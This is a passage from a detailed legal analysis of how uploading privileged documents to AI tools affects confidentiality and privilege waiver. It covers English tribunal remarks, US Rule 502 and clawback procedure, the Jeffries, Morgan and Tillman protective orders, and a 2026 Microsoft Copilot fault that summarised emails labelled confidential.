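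An AI provider under a good enterprise contract seems similar to the translator. The provider of a consumer tool falls somewhere between the translator and the newspaper, because it does not publish the letter but has not promised to use it only for the summary. Spencer West thinks free tools fall outside the tolerated group, since many let the provider keep inputs and train on them.

Osborne Clarke sees two ways the High Court could decide the question. It might hold that uploading information to a consumer tool does not automatically put it in the public domain. Or it might borrow a strict rule from patent law, under which an invention becomes public as soon as the inventor tells one person who has no duty of confidence and is free to use the information. The tribunal's phrase would then be technically correct, because the provider would be the one member of the public who is free to use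 the letter.

The patent analogy is clever but not very convincing. Patent law refuses a monopoly over something the public is already free to use, so one unrestricted recipient matters a good deal. Privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to lawyers, and a company that may train on a letter but may not post it online threatens that much less. The provider's own privacy policy and data-protection law also restrict what it can do with the letter. The best argument for a strict rule is convenience. Osborne Clarke notes that users can often change how a tool treats their inputs, and judges may not want to hear evidence about each user's settings.

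A client could still easily lose under the nuanced approach. If the terms let the provider keep the text and use it for its own purposes, the text was not shared for a limited purpose, and the arrangement is hard to call confidential. Fields reads both *Munir* and *Heppner* as depending on whether the user agreed to let a third party see, keep or reuse the material. That is a good question, and the one Rakoff comes closest to answering when he discusses Anthropic's policy. The tribunal did not ask it, however, and its judgment contains nothing about OpenAI's terms.

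### A lawyer's mistake and a client's privilege

The privilege in Mohammed's emails belonged to his clients. None of them had agreed to the uploads, and he was only now going to tell them. Yet the judges wrote that such an upload would "breach client confidentiality and waive legal privilege". These two effects are hard to reconcile, because a lawyer breaches confidence by acting without the client's permission, while waiver, in the ordinary sense, is a choice that the client makes or authorises.

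One way to make sense of the tribunal's view is that a lawyer can act for the client. A solicitor who quotes his client's legal advice in a court document normally binds the client, because the opponent is entitled to assume that the solicitor has authority. That reasoning fits a ChatGPT summary badly, because OpenAI is not an opponent and has not relied on anything.

The law firm Hill Dickinson's *One wrong click* takes the strict view that privilege is lost once confidentiality is compromised, whether deliberately or by accident, and cannot be recovered. That makes sense for a document that really is public, because a court cannot make it confidential again. It makes much less sense for a letter in one company's logs, because the client could still ask the company to delete it and a court could still order the company not to use it. So the argument that a lawyer's slip destroys the client's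 privilege depends on the judges' claim that uploading a letter puts it in the public domain, which is the weakest part of their remarks.

English law otherwise tends to protect clients' privilege. Legal Futures' *The SRA and privileged material* (2026) explains that firms must now leave privileged material out of everything they disclose to the SRA. A solicitor who reports himself to the SRA for uploading a client's letter must therefore withhold the letter as privileged. It would be strange if uploading it to improve his writing had already waived that privilege.

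### "Without these risks"

The tribunal's second claim was that closed tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" can summarise documents "without these risks". Fields thinks the judges were right about Copilot by accident, since they never examined the contract that protects its users. That seems correct for the enterprise version. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, notes that the tribunal set no comprehensive test for a safe system, so a solicitor using a different product has to work out whether it counts as closed in the tribunal's sense.

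"Without these risks" is too strong even for a tool with excellent terms. A contract sets out what the provider may do, but the software can still fail to work as promised, as a Copilot fault involving confidential emails showed in 2026.

Using a closed tool also does not satisfy the other requirements of privilege. Osborne Clarke doubts that a conversation with any AI system counts as a communication between lawyer and client. A lawyer's own prompts may qualify as working papers, which English law protects even if the client never sees them, but some decisions limit that protection to papers that reveal the lawyer's advice. Working-paper protection would not help a client who consults the tool alone.

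Institutions have an extra problem because English courts generally count as the client only those whom the organisation has authorised to seek and receive legal advice, a narrower view than the U.S. Supreme Court took in *Upjohn*. If the governing board's secretary is in that group, her summary of the lawyer's memo should be as safe as the memo. If a finance officer outside the group uses the same Copilot account to analyse why the contractor's payments were late, legal advice privilege may not cover the result, whatever the quality of the software, and the university would have to argue that the dominant purpose of the analysis was the lawsuit.

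### What the regulators did with it

*Munir* binds no court, but it has influenced the profession considerably. The Bar Standards Board (2026), which regulates barristers, issued AI guidance on 18 May. According to Legal Cheek's *Hands off ChatGPT* (2026), it warns that free tools like ChatGPT will generally be unsuitable for legal work. Fields says that this guidance and the generative AI material from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, both cite the tribunal's warning. The Law Society (2026) also published a technology guide in March that stresses data protection and human oversight.

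The SRA was more careful than the tribunal. Its warning notice of 17 August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), quotes the sentence about client letters only as far as the words "public domain", then states in the SRA's own words that such use "will likely" breach confidentiality and that privilege "may be" permanently waived. The notice also drops the simple division between open and closed tools, since paid tools can put confidentiality at risk as well as free ones, depending on their terms, settings and technical design. Under the notice, solicitors should check that client data stays in a secure environment, that no unauthorised third party has access to it, and that the provider does not train on it without explicit authorisation or keep it longer than necessary. In-house lawyers should take particular care with tools their employer built for other kinds of work.

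This is better guidance than the judgment because it sets out what a solicitor should check. A solicitor who ignores it also risks disciplinary action, whatever the High Court eventually decides about privilege. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *SRA cites hallucinations and client confidentiality concerns in AI warning note*, though these cover false citations and poor supervision as well as confidentiality.

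The next change may come through court procedure. At the end of October the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* adds that the Council wants new court rules on the subject. The proposal is mainly about the reliability of evidence, but an opponent who learns from a declaration that a witness statement went through a chatbot can be expected to ask which one, and what else the witness's lawyers put into it. Those questions may finally bring the High Court a case in which a party argues whether uploading privileged material waives its protection.

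### The view from South Africa

South African law has the same two forms of privilege as English law and the same requirement of confidentiality. It has no definitive ruling on AI, so lawyers there look to foreign decisions. *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege* (Jacklin-Levin, 2026), published on 12 November, sets out how one partner at the law firm Bowmans interprets them.

She describes *Munir* as an April 2026 decision holding that a lawyer had waived privilege by uploading client letters. The date is wrong, and she treats a passing remark as a holding. The tribunal did not rule on whether any particular letter had lost its privilege. Spencer West expects *Munir* to be highly persuasive in the British Virgin Islands too, and a court there would benefit from reading the tribunal's paragraph itself.

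Jacklin-Levin's test is more useful than the tribunal's. She says a system should be closed "in a legal and contractual sense", not just a technical one. The provider must be contractually bound to keep inputs confidential and must not train on them, and the organisation must strictly control access. She adds that the person making the request should be a qualified lawyer acting in a legal role, because South African privilege covers dealings with a human legal adviser, not a client's research with software. An in-house lawyer's commercial advice is not privileged either.

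Her requirement of a lawyer makes sense when someone asks a tool for legal advice, because the tool cannot act as one. It is less obviously necessary when a secretary asks for a summary of advice that a lawyer has already given. The memo was already privileged, and if the system is closed in Jacklin-Levin's sense, summarising it disclosed nothing to anyone not already bound to keep it secret.

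## Jeffries v. Harcros: mistaken disclosure and getting documents back from an AI tool

A party that mistakenly hands over a privileged document in a federal lawsuit can often get it back with the privilege intact. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the conditions, and the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern what the other side must do with its copies. These rules depend on someone being able to find those copies. In *Jeffries v. Harcros*, decided in March 2026, a federal judge in Kansas accepted that finding them may be impossible once a document has gone into a consumer AI tool.

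### Rule 502 and its conditions

Congress enacted Rule 502 in 2008. The drafting committee explained why in a note reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023). Lawyers feared that one mistaken disclosure in a large exchange of documents would waive privilege for a whole subject, so they checked everything first, at prohibitive cost to their clients.

Rule 502(a) addresses that fear. When a party waives protection by disclosing protected material in a federal proceeding, or to a federal office or agency, the waiver extends to undisclosed material only if it was intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and they "ought in fairness to be considered together". A mistaken disclosure can therefore never cause subject-matter waiver under the rule. The committee expressly rejected a 1989 D.C. Circuit decision, which had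 held that an accidental disclosure in discovery automatically waived protection for the whole subject.

Under Rule 502(b), a mistaken disclosure waives protection for the disclosed document itself unless the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to put it right.

Arena Investors failed the second in August 2026. It had lent $10 million to a businessman, suspected him of misusing the money, and voluntarily gave federal prosecutors more than 22,000 documents. About a year later it realised that over 5,400 of them were privileged, and it sent a clawback letter within 24 hours. Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* reports that Judge Subramanian, of the federal court in Manhattan, nevertheless found that Arena had waived privilege in all of them. Arena's lawyers had told their document-review vendor to mark a document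 as non-privileged if it contained a privilege term and any of seven names, one of which belonged to one of Arena's own lawyers. The lawyers also hadn't checked a decent sample by hand, although they had no deadline.

Under the drafters' note to Rule 502, a party that used "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" to look for privileged documents may have taken reasonable steps. After the Arena ruling, a party that relies on an AI tool for this screening should expect a judge to ask who wrote the tool's instructions and who checked the results.

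Parties can avoid most of this argument by planning ahead. Under Rule 502(e) they can agree that mistakes will not waive protection, but the agreement binds nobody else. Under Rule 502(d) a federal court can order that disclosure connected with the lawsuit before it waives nothing, and the order holds in every other federal or state proceeding. The judge does not need the parties' consent and can protect them however careless they were. Without a court order, an agreement between the university and the contractor would not stop another supplier with a similar grievance from arguing that the university waived privilege in a memo it produced by mistake.

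### An ordinary day in the office

Rule 502(b) covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. It therefore doesn't apply when an assistant, as part of routine work, pastes the lawyer's memo into ChatGPT to save the trustees some reading. Rule 502(a) has the same limit, so its protection against subject-matter waiver doesn't apply either. A later 502(d) order would not help, because it reaches only disclosures connected with the lawsuit.

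The outcome is less clear if the university's own lawyer pastes the memo into a tool while sorting documents for a federal lawsuit. The text of Rule 502(b) refers to disclosure made "in" a federal proceeding, but the committee's note uses the looser phrase "in connection with". An order under Rule 502(d) is safer because that rule covers disclosure "connected with" the litigation, and lawyers who plan to use an AI provider can ask the judge to name the provider in the order.

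The assistant's upload falls under the common law of waiver, on which American courts have never agreed. If the contractor sues for breach of contract, state law normally governs the privilege, even in federal court, so the answer may depend on the state. The committee's note describes three approaches:

- Under the strict test, any mistaken disclosure waives protection, whatever precautions the holder took.
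- Under the lenient test, only an intentional disclosure does. A court ruling summarised by the law firm Liskow describes this as requiring a "knowing and intentional relinquishment" of the privilege.
- Under the middle test, which most courts used and on which the drafters based Rule 502(b), the holder loses protection by being careless and slow to ask for the document back.

The university should win under the lenient test, because the assistant did not mean to give up the privilege and had no authority to do so. It loses under the strict test unless the court holds that uploading to an AI provider is not a disclosure. The result under the middle test depends on the precautions already discussed, such as a ban on consumer tools, and on how quickly the university responded. The university should delete the chat, switch off training, ask the provider in writing to delete anything it still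 holds, and record when it took each step.

The contractor will say, with some justice, that there was no accident, because the assistant pasted the memo on purpose, whereas the typical mistaken disclosure is a privileged file that slips into a pile of others. But a person can intend to use a service and still be mistaken about who will be able to see the document. The nearest precedent is *Harleysville v. Holding Funeral Home*, a 2017 dispute about an insurer's error with a file-sharing site. A magistrate judge had ruled against the insurer, but Nelson (2017) reports in *Decision Reversed* that a federal judge in Virginia held that the error had waived neither privilege nor work-product protection. The comparison favours the university in that a stranger cannot browse ChatGPT's logs, but, like the comparison with cloud storage, it is weakened by the provider's own use of the text.

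Some states have written their own rules. In California, according to the Daily Journal's *The limits of inadvertent disclosure*, accidentally producing a document does not by itself waive privilege. Tennessee Courts' *Rules of Evidence* contain the three conditions of Rule 502(b) but omit the words limiting them to disclosures made in a proceeding, so a Tennessee university could try to use them for an office upload. The opening provision of Minnesota's version, however, published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, applies only to disclosures made in a state court proceeding. Elsewhere a judge may apply Rule 502(b) by analogy because it reflects the majority view, but the rule does not require this. A court that still followed the D.C. Circuit's old view could extend the waiver to other memos on the same subject.

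### Return, sequester or destroy

A party that produces a protected document in discovery can notify everyone who received it and state the basis for its claim. Paragraph (b)(5)(B) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* then requires each recipient to promptly return, sequester (lock away) or destroy the information "and any copies it has". The recipient may not use or disclose the information until the claim is resolved, and must take reasonable steps to retrieve anything it has already passed on. If it doubts the claim, it can give the document to the judge under seal and ask for a ruling. The producing party must preserve the information in the meantime.

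This procedure does not settle whether the mistake waived the privilege, so a recipient may have to lock away a document that it is later allowed to use.

Amendments to the civil rules, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) adopted with effect from 1 December 2025, encourage parties to discuss these matters early. Rule 26(f)(3)(D) now requires the parties' discovery plan to cover when and how they will log the documents they withhold. If they have agreed a procedure for documents produced by mistake, the plan must also give their views on whether to ask for an order under Rule 502. Rule 16(b)(3)(B)(iv) lets the judge put all of this in the scheduling order. Berman (2026) notes in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* that the 2015 amendments had already encouraged Rule 502 orders, apparently without enough success.

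Neither amendment mentions AI, but the discovery plan is the natural place for the parties to raise it. The litigator Darryl Graham expects that judges will increasingly want them to do so (Bloomberg Government, *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*, 2026).

### What the Kansas judge decided

The plaintiffs in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, live within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City, Kansas, and say that its emissions injured them. They are suing Harcros, Philips and Elementis, companies that have owned or run the plant over several decades.

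The protective order already restricted AI use on documents that a party had marked "Confidential". Anyone who wanted to use a tool had to tell the other side, which could object. The tool had to run in a secure environment, and the parties had to delete the documents when the case ended. No tool could train on the documents unless it was used only for this lawsuit. The defendants asked Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell to extend these terms to everything produced in discovery, and she agreed on 25 March 2026. The parties can still use closed tools, but they can't upload any document produced in discovery to an open one, even if it isn't confidential.

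The plaintiffs called this an "umbrella" order, a type that courts dislike because it labels all discovery as protected without review. Mitchell replied that the parties would still go through the documents to decide which were confidential. The plaintiffs also said that losing cheap tools would raise their costs, but they offered no figures. The judge added that the restriction put the same financial burden on both sides. That is doubtful, because a closed tool takes up more of a small plaintiffs' firm's budget than of a multinational's, but without figures she had little evidence to weigh.

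The plaintiffs' First Amendment argument failed because the order leaves the parties free to publish non-confidential documents, whether by posting them on a website or giving them to a newspaper. They had used that freedom to argue that pasting a document into ChatGPT could do no more harm than posting it online. Mitchell found the comparison unpersuasive because AI tools could gather information in a "centralized repository" on a new scale, and because nobody could effectively claw it back.

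The plaintiffs' comparison was better than she acknowledged, because anyone can copy a document from a website and the person who posted it cannot recall the copies. Her stronger argument was that companies would produce less and redact more if opponents could upload everything to an open tool, since parties often have to produce documents full of irrelevant material. People rarely post a whole production online, but uploading all of it is the obvious way to use an AI tool.

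Mitchell also thought that such uploads might break European data-protection law because the defendants' employees had not consented. Consent is only one of several grounds for using personal data under that law, so this part of the ruling needed more argument.

The defendants argued that clawback is "practically impossible" because an open tool uses whatever people submit to keep improving itself, so nobody can later remove a document that turns out to be privileged. They filed no affidavit from a cybersecurity expert. The plaintiffs complained about that and called the argument speculative but, as Mitchell noted, the plaintiffs never directly answered it. She decided that the defendants had "the better arguments" and listed the inability to claw information back among the "very real security risks" of public AI tools.

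The law firm Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) correctly reports that the court agreed with the defendants on this point. But the judge was applying a flexible "good cause" standard to a plausible argument that the plaintiffs had not answered. She also based her decision partly on the facts of the case, namely that the documents came from a critical infrastructure industry and that there was a risk of breaking privacy laws. She did not decide whether an upload waives privilege.

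### Is clawback really impossible?

The defendants' argument runs together three things that can happen to an uploaded document, and it is right about only one of them.

The first is training. A chatbot's underlying model does not normally change each time someone types into it. Providers collect conversations and later use some of them to train new versions. Until then, a document is an ordinary stored file that the provider can delete. After training, the defendants are largely right, because the text has slightly altered a huge number of numerical settings that also encode everything else the model has learned, leaving no separate record to delete. The provider could train the model again without the document, but no sensible judge would order that for one memo. Machine unlearning methods try to suppress particular content without full retraining, but researchers have often recovered material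 that was supposed to be gone. Even so, a model that has seen a memo once is very unlikely to recite it, for the reasons that weakened the same argument in *Heppner*, so the contractor would find it hard to use whatever trace remains.

Retention is different because logs are ordinary records that a provider can delete. The obstacles to deletion are legal and contractual, such as the preservation order against OpenAI and the long retention periods in consumer terms. The duty in Rule 26(b)(5)(B) binds the party that received the document, and the AI provider is not a party. The recipient can ask the provider to delete the text, but can usually enforce that request only through the contract.

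Retrieval tools store documents in a workspace and search them to answer questions. Clawback from these tools is possible if deletion covers the file, the extracted text, any saved summaries and the vectors. *AI in Litigation*, by the consulting firm BRG, warns lawyers not to assume that it does. The paper says it is an open question whether a contractual right to delete satisfies a court's confidentiality order when the data survives as vectors. The warning is sensible, but the technology itself doesn't prevent deletion. Vectors sit in a database, usually with a label showing which document they came from, so a provider can delete them if it has built the system to do so. Since researchers have rebuilt text from vectors, a court should treat any that remain as copies.

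The original order in *Jeffries* let an AI tool learn from confidential documents if the parties used that tool only for this case and destroyed the information afterwards. This addressed the training problem, because parties who can discard the whole tool don't have to extract a single document from it.

Even if retrieving a document is "practically impossible", the holder may still keep privilege, because Rule 502(b) requires reasonable steps to rectify the error but does not require those steps to succeed. A university that contacts the provider at once can meet this requirement even if the reply is unhelpful. Graham says neither *Jeffries* nor the Colorado ruling in *Morgan v. V2X* decides what follows if someone breaks such an order, or whether clawback would work once a model has trained on the material.

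### The contract terms in Morgan

Five days after *Jeffries*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado amended the protective order in *Morgan*, in the same ruling that recognised a self-represented litigant's work-product protection. Judge Braswell's clause covers only information that a party has marked confidential, but it sets out more exactly what a safe tool must offer. Nobody may put such information into an AI platform unless the contract meets these terms:

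- The provider may not store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
- It may not disclose inputs to a third party unless that is essential to delivering the service, and any such third party must accept obligations at least as protective as the order's.
- The user must be able to have all the confidential information removed or deleted on request.

A party that relies on these terms must also keep written proof of them. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* calls this framework the most detailed of those it describes.

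Braswell had rejected drafts from both sides. She thought V2X had fitted its version to its own contracts with AI providers, and that Morgan's was too vague and dealt mainly with hackers. But Morgan's draft would have barred any platform whose terms allowed the provider's staff to review uploads, and Braswell's clause does not mention staff review. Her clause also does not clearly forbid a provider to keep inputs for purposes other than training, such as detecting abuse. It relies instead on the right to delete, which helps only if the user remembers to use it and deletion reaches every copy.

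The clause may also cover more than she intended. BRG notes that "any modern artificial intelligence platform" could include products that lawyers have used for years, such as Westlaw and the document-review system Relativity. Braswell acknowledged that her terms disadvantage self-represented litigants, who are unlikely to be able to afford enterprise tools. She therefore warned the parties not to mark too much as confidential.

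On 2 December 2026 Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland, of the same Kansas court as Mitchell, ruled that Alan Tillman had broken a clause of this kind in the *Airbnb v. Tillman* protective order. Tillman was representing himself in a trademark case. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, explains that he had given OpenAI's Codex, connected to his ChatGPT account, access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. The order required him to first certify certain safeguards in writing, including deletion, and he had not done so. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. The judge treated the access as submission. That must be right, at least where the model runs on the provider's servers, because the model cannot review a report without receiving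 the text.

### Forty memos among 200,000 documents

Suppose the contractor's lawsuit is in federal court. The university produces 200,000 documents, including 40 privileged memos from its lawyers. The contractor's law firm loads everything into a closed AI review platform, which indexes the documents, summarises each one and drafts a chronology of the dispute. Two weeks later the firm sends a letter mentioning a settlement figure that appears only in one of the memos.

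The committee's note to Rule 502 does not require a party to recheck documents after producing them, but it does require the party to follow up obvious signs of a mistake, and the letter is one. The university should search for other memos straight away and send a notice that identifies all 40 and gives the basis for each claim. It should also ask the firm to deal with anything the software has made from them.

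The wording of Rule 26(b)(5)(B) supports applying the firm's duty to the summaries as well as the 40 files, even if the firm argues that the summaries are its own. The duty applies to the "information", and a summary of a memo contains the memo's information. The table sets out a reasonable way to comply.

| What the firm has | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The 40 memos | Lock them away, or return or destroy them |
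| A summary of each memo | Treat it exactly like the memo |
| The chronology | Delete it and have the software draft another without the memos |
| The search index and vectors | Remove the entries for the memos, then search for a distinctive phrase to check |
| Logs of questions and answers | Block access to the affected entries, but keep them until the dispute ends |
| Copies held by the platform's provider | Ask for deletion and get written confirmation |
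| Emails that quote a summary | Recall them and tell the recipients not to use them |

Hiding the 40 files from the document list is not enough, because the platform might still use its index to answer a question about settlement. The firm loses little by deleting the summaries, since the software can write them again if the judge rejects the university's claim. It has more reason to keep the logs, which may be the only evidence of who read what. If the firm had let an AI agent browse a folder freely, as Tillman did, the logs might be the only way to find out which memos it had opened.

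The university will want to see those logs, but the firm can cite *Tremblay* and refuse to hand over its lawyers' questions. A signed statement of what the firm removed would usually be enough. If the university doubts the statement, the judge can look at the logs in private.

The firm can also argue that the university waived the privilege by being careless. Without a court order, Rule 502(b) governs this question, and the small share of privileged documents helps the university. The 40 memos are 0.02 per cent of the production, so a random sample of 500 documents would have had only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. By contrast, nearly a quarter of Arena's documents were privileged, so a sample of just 20 would almost certainly have included some. The judge will still want to know how the university screened the documents, such as whether it searched for its lawyers' names.

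The firm might add that the disclosure was extensive because its software had already put the memos' contents into summaries and a chronology. Courts considered the extent of disclosure before Rule 502, and the committee's note says the rule leaves room for that factor. But the rule's text concerns the steps the holder took, and the university did not choose the contractor's software. If the university wins, the mistake waives nothing in any federal or state proceeding. If it loses, its privilege is waived for the 40 memos but, under Rule 502(a), not for its other legal advice on the subject.

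A well-drafted 502(d) order avoids a dispute over waiver. Berman quotes a model order from the federal court in Maryland. It treats every disclosure as inadvertent, unless a party made it to support its own case, and deems the producing party to have taken reasonable precautions "regardless of any argument or circumstances suggesting otherwise". If an order protects only "inadvertent" disclosure without defining it, the judge may fill the gap with Rule 502(b). Under an order like Maryland's, the contractor can still argue that a particular memo was never privileged, but he can't argue that the university waived privilege through carelessness.

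Either side may end up needing such an order. According to Paul Weiss, a party in *Rajala v. McGuire Woods* benefited from a 502(d) order that it had earlier opposed.

The order would protect the university's legal rights in the memos, but it would not by itself control where copies go. The university also needs a clause on AI tools. The broad *Jeffries* version works better here than the *Morgan* one, because Braswell's terms in *Morgan* apply to documents marked confidential, and a memo disclosed by mistake may not be marked. The university should also ask for a deadline by which a recipient must delete summaries and index entries after a clawback notice.

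The contractor's lawyer will still remember the settlement figure. Rule 26 forbids her to use it while the claim is pending, and she must keep ignoring it if the university wins, but the university would find it very hard to prove that the figure had not influenced her next offer.

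## The Microsoft Copilot fault of 2026: an office assistant summarises confidential emails

In early 2026 Microsoft Copilot summarised emails that customers had set it to ignore. The British judges in *Munir* named Copilot as a closed tool that could summarise client letters safely, and the judges in *Jeffries* and *Morgan* let parties use closed AI tools on documents from a lawsuit. Nobody appears to have litigated the fault, but it raises a harder waiver question than the chatbot cases do, because the affected customers had business contracts with Microsoft and had switched on a control meant to keep Copilot away from sensitive mail.

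### How labelled emails got into the answers

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, finds documents itself, whereas someone using a chatbot has to supply them. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails, chats and files that the employee has permission to open. It then sends the question and the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

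Microsoft offers two controls that work together. A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", on an email or file. A data-loss-prevention rule is an instruction that the software enforces, such as blocking staff from emailing card numbers to outsiders. Administrators can write a rule to exclude anything with a given label from Copilot. Microsoft (2025) notified customers that it was extending these rules to emails, with a public preview in June and general release planned for August.

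A label without a rule may achieve nothing. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check both before they tell the legal department that Copilot can't read its files. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes what happens when both are in place. The blogger sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. (Even a successful block thus reveals that a confidential email on the subject exists, which could matter if the subject is someone's dismissal.)

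In advisory CW1226324, Microsoft attributed the rule's failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders do not seem to have been affected.

Those two folders contain a lot of legal advice. A lawyer's Sent Items hold the opinions the lawyer has emailed, and Drafts hold unsent versions. A client's Sent Items hold replies, which usually quote the message they answer. For this reason, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could also read incoming mail, although the fault did not affect inboxes.

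Customers reported the problem on 21 January 2026. Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February, was rolling out a fix by 10 February, and expected to finish by 24 February. CPO Magazine says confidential emails from before 20 February may have been affected. The fix reached customers at different times, so an institution checking its own exposure should use the later dates.

It is not clear when the fault began. Office 365 for IT Pros said Microsoft should publish a report explaining whether the error had always existed or a later change had introduced it. Microsoft did not offer the block on labelled emails before June 2025, so the fault lasted at most about eight months.

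### What Microsoft said

Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Copilot had returned content only from emails the user had written, in the user's own folders. Microsoft conceded that it had not intended this behaviour but said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". That wording is generous to Microsoft, because the customers' policies were still in the settings but the software was not applying them in two folders.

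The statement gives no start date and no number of affected customers or emails. It also leaves open whether Microsoft kept any of the summaries.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts that users saw only what they were entitled to see, but calls this "entirely beside the point" because the customers had not authorised the AI tool to process the emails. This is a fair complaint about the product, and data-protection regulators might agree. But privilege depends largely on who learned of the advice, so Microsoft's point about access is the important one for waiver.

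Willing reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that the NHS, Britain's public health service, logged the fault and that the European Parliament blocked built-in AI features. An entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), states that the fault "led to privacy breaches". However, an AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. A log entry is evidence that an organisation noticed the fault, but not that the wrong person read its email.

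### Did the fault waive anything?

Suppose the university was one of the affected customers. Its lawyer emailed the memo on the contractor's lawsuit to the board secretary with a "Confidential" label. The secretary replied with a question, quoting the memo. In late January she asked Copilot what she still had to do that week, and the answer included the settlement figure.

If Microsoft's account is right, only the secretary, who already had the memo, read the answer. The contractor would have to argue that the university disclosed the advice to Microsoft. But Microsoft's servers already held the university's email, and courts have generally not treated that as waiver. Copilot had Microsoft process text it already stored. Unless the Copilot contract gives Microsoft more freedom than the email contract does, Microsoft appears to have gained nothing.

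The contractor's position looks even weaker when labelled emails are compared with unlabelled ones. Copilot summarises unlabelled emails by design, and much legal advice is sent without a label. The fault only made Copilot treat labelled emails in two folders the same way. If that waived privilege, every organisation that uses Copilot has also waived it for any unlabelled legal email the assistant has drawn on, and a judge would need a very good reason to accept that.

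The contractor can reply that the label is evidence against the university, because the university had decided that the memo was too sensitive for Copilot. But the label also shows that the processing went against the university's instructions, which makes it hard to call voluntary.

The university's precautions would matter under the middle test for mistaken disclosure, which depends on whether the holder was careful and responded quickly. The university had labelled the memo and written the rule, and the error was Microsoft's, whereas Arena Investors lost its privilege because of its own lawyers' instructions to a vendor. A judge also should not expect the university to have spotted the problem itself. The blogger at Office 365 for IT Pros writes about these controls for a living, and he learned that his own account was affected only when a reader left a comment.

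Some institutions would have a weaker case. One that had labels but no rule for Copilot could not blame the fault. Microsoft's 2025 notice limited the email block to messages sent on or after 1 January 2025, so the block did not protect an opinion emailed before then, even when the software worked. Bertram also warns that citations and file titles can still reveal information, and that a user can get round the block by uploading the document directly.

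The university should also have acted once it knew about the fault. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, notes that Microsoft's compliance software audits every Copilot interaction and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. The university could use these records to find out which answers had drawn on labelled mail and who had received them. It should also check the copies themselves, because someone collecting documents for the lawsuit could hand over an unlabelled summary without realising that it contains legal advice.

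An attack that let strangers read the mail would raise different questions. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed what they called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, which needs no action by the victim. Courts have so far been unwilling to treat a theft as the victim's waiver, but the victim would still have to show that it took reasonable care.

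### Staff who can see too much

Copilot can put privilege at greater risk when it works as designed than when it malfunctions. It shows employees only what they have permission to open, but those permissions are often far broader than anyone intended.

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. The sketch is fiction, but Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells software for policing AI agents, says he has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. Typical causes are sites shared with the whole company and group permissions that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls such oversharing one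 of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

Bargury's explanation is persuasive despite his commercial interest in it. Permissions were always too loose, but curious employees gave up after a few failed searches, whereas software keeps looking. An office that relied on nobody finding a confidential folder has lost its main protection, even though its settings haven't changed.

To preserve privilege, an institution must reasonably limit who sees legal advice inside the institution as well as outside it. American courts commonly ask whether a company limited a document to employees who needed it. In *FTC v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2002), the D.C. Circuit required the company to show that it had restricted circulation in keeping with the confidentiality it claimed, but not to justify every employee's access. A company can meet that standard even if its mailing list was somewhat too broad, but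 is less likely to meet it if the document was on a site open to all staff.

Suppose the board office keeps its legal memos on such a site, and a facilities manager asks Copilot about the contractor's unfinished building work and gets an answer that includes the lawyer's view of the claim. The manager is neither an outsider nor an adversary, so work-product protection should survive. Attorney-client privilege is less safe, and the most damaging evidence against the university would be the site's settings rather than the manager's question. The contractor could have relied on those settings before Copilot existed, but he would have struggled to show that anybody had opened the file, which an audit log may now record.

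Administrators can fix most of this. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery hides a site from Copilot but does not change who can open the files, so the university would still have to correct the permissions. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* encourages health bodies to assess what information they hold before adopting the tool. The NHS's *Copilot technical readiness guide* requires organisations to join a common labelling policy before they take any licences.

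*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments for fear of exposing confidential data. CoreView, which commissioned the research, sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, so the figure may be too high.

### Is an AI provider like a document host?

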